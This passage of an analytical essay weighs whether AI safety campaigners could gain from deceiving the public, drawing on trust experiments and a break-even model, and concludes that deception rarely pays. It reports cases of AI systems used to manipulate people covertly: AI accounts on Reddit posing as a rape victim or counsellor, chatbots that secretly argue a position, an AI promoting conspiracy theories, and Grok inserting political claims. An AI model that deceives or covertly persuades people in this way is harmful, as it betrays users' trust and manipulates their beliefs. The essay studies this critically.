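Exaggeration about AI would be unusually hard to prove. A vaccine's effectiveness can eventually be measured, but there is no agreed figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a ten-year forecast can't be proved wrong until the ten years are up. Exposing a campaign would therefore require evidence of what the campaigners privately believed. This difficulty protects people who sincerely hold alarming views, but it also lets opponents call any alarming forecast a lie.

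Opponents could make that accusation sound plausible even without a leak. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, which tends to highlight extreme promises and threats. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether that debate represented their opinions. An opponent could present any difference between researchers' and campaigners' views as proof of dishonesty, although people can disagree about a risk without anyone lying.

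Some of the worry the exaggeration created would probably outlast the exposure. In the experiment by Xiang and Neo, corrections removed less than half of the good impression left by false statistics. People might therefore stop believing the campaign but stay more worried about AI than an honest campaign would have made them. This would benefit the policy, which counts against the claim that exaggeration always defeats its own purpose.

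### A hidden sponsor

Experiments on AI-written material are a useful test of concealment, because they compare organisations that admit something mildly embarrassing with organisations caught hiding it. For *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four health messages from the CDC in December 2024, on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the messages. Others saw no label, or one denying any use of AI. Another group saw no label and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it.

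People who knew from the start that AI was used rated the CDC's trustworthiness within 0.01 points, on a seven-point scale, of people who never heard about AI. People who found out afterwards rated it 0.51 points lower. The gap between admitted and discovered use is about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the 0.36 in the experiment on preselected answers.

However, the label made the messages slightly less credible (by 0.18 points), and people learned less from them. Long and colleagues report that learning fell by 17%, but their coefficient implies that the *odds* of a correct answer fell by 17%. Since participants got nearly 80% of the questions right, the share of correct answers fell by only about three percentage points.

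Other researchers found that admission also damages trust in the speaker. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work did not prevent the loss. Trust fell even further if someone else revealed the AI use.

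The difference may exist because students and clients expect personal effort from a professor or designer, whereas few people care who drafts the CDC's social media posts. In all the studies, discovery damaged trust more than admission did.

A secret sponsor should damage trust more than a secret drafting tool, because it gives people a reason to doubt the campaign's motives. The upper figure of 0.8 comes from Lock and Seele's astroturfing experiment, in which the campaign had also paid people to pose as citizens. A group with real members that hid only its funding would probably lose less trust.

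The sponsor's identity also matters, and an AI company would be among the worst sponsors. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if the campaign's warnings were accurate, people would wonder whether the company had paid for them because strict rules would hurt smaller rivals, or because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. A charity with no stake in the industry would raise fewer doubts, although people would still ask why the campaign had hidden the charity's role.

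### Covert persuasion by AI

In 2025 the public learned that researchers at the University of Zurich had covertly used AI accounts to try to persuade people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted between November 2024 and March 2025. According to The Decoder, they made 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", the symbol users award to a commenter who changes their view.

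*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments and found that the AI had claimed a personal identity in 43% of them. The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Retraction Watch, 2025). The experimenters also used AI to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that it could tailor its replies.

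The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic's "high societal importance" made the study crucial. They had wanted to learn how dangerous AI persuasion could be, and said they could not have done so if they had told people about the AI. A safety campaign would probably make a similar defence.

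This defence won little sympathy. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company was considering legal action. The university had formally warned the lead researcher but initially said the risks were minimal and blocking publication would be disproportionate. In a later statement, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), it promised a critical review of its procedures and said the researchers had decided not to publish, which meant giving up the result for which they had deceived people.

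One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, but that these researchers had crossed a line by manipulating members without asking. A campaign that openly invited people to debate an AI would avoid that complaint.

Nobody measured trust before and after the revelation, so the case shows the kind of reaction to expect but not its size. Angry users were more likely to comment than indifferent ones, and people who join a forum to debate other people may mind fake participants more than most. But the exposure could also damage users' trust in one another. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. After a similar exposure, strangers online could dismiss real supporters of AI regulation as the campaign's chatbots.

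An AI safety campaign would also be accused of hypocrisy, which the Zurich researchers largely escaped, because it would have used the kind of manipulation it was warning against. The exposure might make its warning that AI can secretly influence people more believable, since the campaign would have proved it, but it would also give people a good reason not to listen to the campaign about anything else.

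### How much covert AI persuasion achieves

A thorough correction seems to undo beliefs that an AI has planted. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

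The second conversation may explain this apparent backfire. An AI that argued against the theory from the start reduced belief by 12 points among other participants, who had not been misled. The experiment therefore can't show whether learning about the deception had any effect of its own. Almost all of the theories were also false. If a campaign had used false evidence for a real danger, anyone correcting it honestly could reject the evidence but would still have to say that the danger was real.

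Before the correction, participants rated the misleading AI's arguments highly and found it collaborative, and their trust in AI had risen. A campaign monitoring its audience's reactions would have seen no sign of trouble until it was exposed.

Covert persuasion is much weaker when the AI has to wait for a suitable moment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered American voters a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

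This is partly because 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned the policy, and those who did usually heard only a sentence or two about it. The comparison makes open persuasion look more effective than it would be in practice, because participants talked to the chatbot as part of a paid survey, whereas a real campaign would have to find people willing to talk. Covert persuasion could also have worked better with a less cautious chatbot. Still, the result gives a campaign little reason to think secrecy would help.

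Some users also noticed. Users whose chatbot had a hidden aim were more likely than those whose chatbot had none to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them (by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations), and less willing to keep using it or recommend it (by 0.11). Their trust in it did not fall. However, they only suspected persuasion, and they had agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to it. People who read in a newspaper that a campaign had secretly steered their conversations would have proof, and would not have agreed to take part.

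People would probably be more guarded after a public scandal. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that people can instruct AI to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 people, the warning reduced the AI's influence on political opinions by about half, but general trust in AI did not fall significantly. People can evidently resist one use of a technology without rejecting the technology itself. These experiments don't show whether people would be as discriminating about AI safety groups, because no participant learned of a deception by a named organisation.

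### Opponents, company interests and party loyalty

The Abbottabad ruse did most damage where Taliban propaganda reached people who trusted the preachers spreading it. An AI safety campaign would have opponents too, since strict limits could cost companies and investors a lot of money, and they could afford to publicise a leaked email for years. But few people believe them. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), only 13% of Americans said they would be extremely or very likely to believe information that a business had verified, compared with 49% for scientists. An attack on the campaign would therefore do most harm if it came from a respected scientist, and a scientist who felt misled might make it without encouragement from industry.

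Suspicion of AI companies could also hurt uninvolved researchers, many of whom work for those companies or used to. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared public views of scientists in different fields, and ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that AI scientists came last, mainly because of concern about the unintended consequences of their work. This concern is about what AI scientists build rather than what they say, so people who share it may be quite willing to believe a scientist who warns them. But if AI companies turned out to have funded an exposed campaign, these people could easily decide that the scientists warning them were the same ones building the technology.

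Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations have more trust to lose. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which itself campaigns about AI risks, both groups were among the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety, although one in five trusted nobody.

Few other institutions could replace these researchers as a trusted source if they lost their credibility. Only 19% of Americans said they would be very likely to believe information that federal agencies had verified. According to AP-NORC (2026), the share with substantial trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026. In Pew figures reported by The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. Fauci could offset the harm from Trump's endorsement of a vaccine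 because people saw Fauci as an independent expert. On AI, most such experts would come from the group that the exposure had just discredited.

The effect of party loyalty is harder to predict. A report by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, though the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. An exposed campaign would therefore lack the loyal supporters who excuse a president's falsehoods, but would not start with half the country against it.

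That could change quickly if one party took up the campaign's cause and the other used the scandal against it. Views of AI policy already shift with politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. CBS News found Republicans divided on a similar question, while most Democrats and independents were sceptical. With a Republican in the White House, the reversal probably reflects feelings about the administration more than about AI.

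### Evidence that does not depend on the campaign

People also learn about AI from events. According to Velez and colleagues, in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users could see this themselves, so they didn't have to trust a campaign to believe that a company's chatbot could push a political claim on them.

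Such incidents should limit how much an exposure affects public concern. A listener who completely distrusts a warning keeps the belief she already had. If reading about incidents elsewhere had raised that belief from 20% to 40%, distrusting the campaign would leave her at 40%. But if she knew of the incidents only from the campaign's own advertisements, she might doubt that they had happened as described.

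Incidents also make exaggeration less necessary. In a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans taken after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), 64% thought AI was developing too quickly.

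Agreeing with a pollster is easy, and many of these people may care more about prices or immigration when they vote. A campaigner could therefore argue that the public needs a stronger sense of urgency, which exaggeration is meant to create. But a campaign trying to turn existing agreement into action has less to gain from a false belief than one that has to win people over.

### A break-even example

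The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that undetected deception gains a campaign 1 unit of progress towards its goal compared with honesty, while an exposed deception leaves it 4 units worse off than honesty. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the expected gain from deceiving is

1 × (1 − *p*) − 4 × *p* = 1 − 5*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 20%. The table shows how the break-even chance moves with the assumptions.

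| Gain if undetected | Loss if exposed | Deception pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 0 | any | never |

The loss of 10 units could consist of 4 that the campaign itself would lose and 6 that other safety groups would lose through spillover. A campaign that counted only its own losses would accept a 15% risk of exposure, even though deception at that risk would do the cause more harm than good on average.

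The chance of exposure also grows with time. At 10% a year, it would reach 19% after two years and 27% after three, so a deception worth the risk in a short campaign would stop being worth it in the third year.

Nobody knows the real figures. To measure the gain, an experimenter would have to compare how much an undetected exaggeration about AI and an honest warning each help a policy. Experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. The overconfident vaccine announcement gained nothing even before its exposure, while a one-sided text about nuclear power left readers more supportive of a new plant than a balanced one did. In the chatbot study by Velez and colleagues, the covert method achieved less than the open one, which would make the gain from secrecy negative.

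The loss is uncertain for a different reason. Experiments measure it as a change in answers about trust, usually within minutes, and they don't show how many legislative votes would change if trust fell by a third of a standard deviation. The loss could be trivial if legislators already supported the policy for their own reasons, or decisive if the vote was close and they were looking for an excuse to oppose it.

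Estimating the chance of exposure is harder still, because deceptions that were never discovered are missing from the record. Suppose journalists have exposed ten deceptive campaigns. The exposure rate is 50% if another ten went undiscovered, but 1% if another 990 did. A campaign's staff would also be poor judges of their own chance of exposure, since people who thought it likely would be less willing to take part.

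### Deceiving people only until an agreement is signed

Someone who thinks AI could end humanity might reply that later trust hardly matters, because the deception has to work only until governments sign a binding agreement. The Iraq war gives this argument some support. The invasion had already happened when the weapons failed to turn up, no later inquiry could undo it, and Blair won the next election. Similarly, when researchers told people about a preselected answer and let them change their decision, only 10 of 415 did.

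In the example above, securing the gain makes little difference by itself. If the campaign keeps its 1 unit after exposure but still suffers the loss of 4, the expected gain becomes 1 − 4*p*, and the break-even chance of exposure rises only from 20% to 25%. The argument must also assume that signing makes most of the loss irrelevant. If only half a unit of the loss still mattered, deception would have a positive expected gain even if exposure were certain.

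The usual answer is that an agreement needs continued support after it is signed. Legislatures have to ratify it and pay for inspections, governments have to tighten the rules as AI changes, and any of them may later want to withdraw. These decisions would require many votes, and they depend on people still believing that the danger is real. The British government lost such a vote on military action in Syria ten years after the invasion of Iraq, though distrust of intelligence was only one likely reason.

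It would also need them in many countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe are more sceptical. A scandal could therefore weaken the agreement in one member country and go almost unnoticed in another, and the withdrawal of one important member might be enough to make the others reconsider.

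This answer is right about agreements that depend on repeated political choices, but it overstates how much compliance depends on trust in the original campaigners. Companies obey rules partly to avoid penalties. An inspectorate can collect its own evidence and hire staff with no connection to the campaign. Governments may stay in an agreement because they fear what their rivals would do without it. Repealing a law takes effort, and people who wanted independent safety standards before the scandal might still want them afterward. If the agreement included strong enforcement from the start, exposure could come too late to do it much harm.

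The plan is more vulnerable before the signing. International agreements can take years to negotiate, and opponents would search for damaging evidence throughout. If the chance of exposure were 10% per year, the chance over five years of negotiation would be 41%. Even a leak in the last month would give every reluctant government a respectable reason to withdraw. If they did, the campaign would have lost its credibility without gaining the agreement.

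Such a campaign would also have difficulty meeting Director's test for permissible lies. Even for an extinction-level harm, the test requires that the lie work substantially better than honest alternatives, and no experiment has shown that exaggeration about AI does. The campaign would also mislead the officials who negotiate the agreement. If they believed the advertised 50% rather than the 5% the campaigners privately accepted, they might agree to rules so burdensome that their successors could not keep them. They might also focus on the advertised danger and neglect one that worried the campaigners more.
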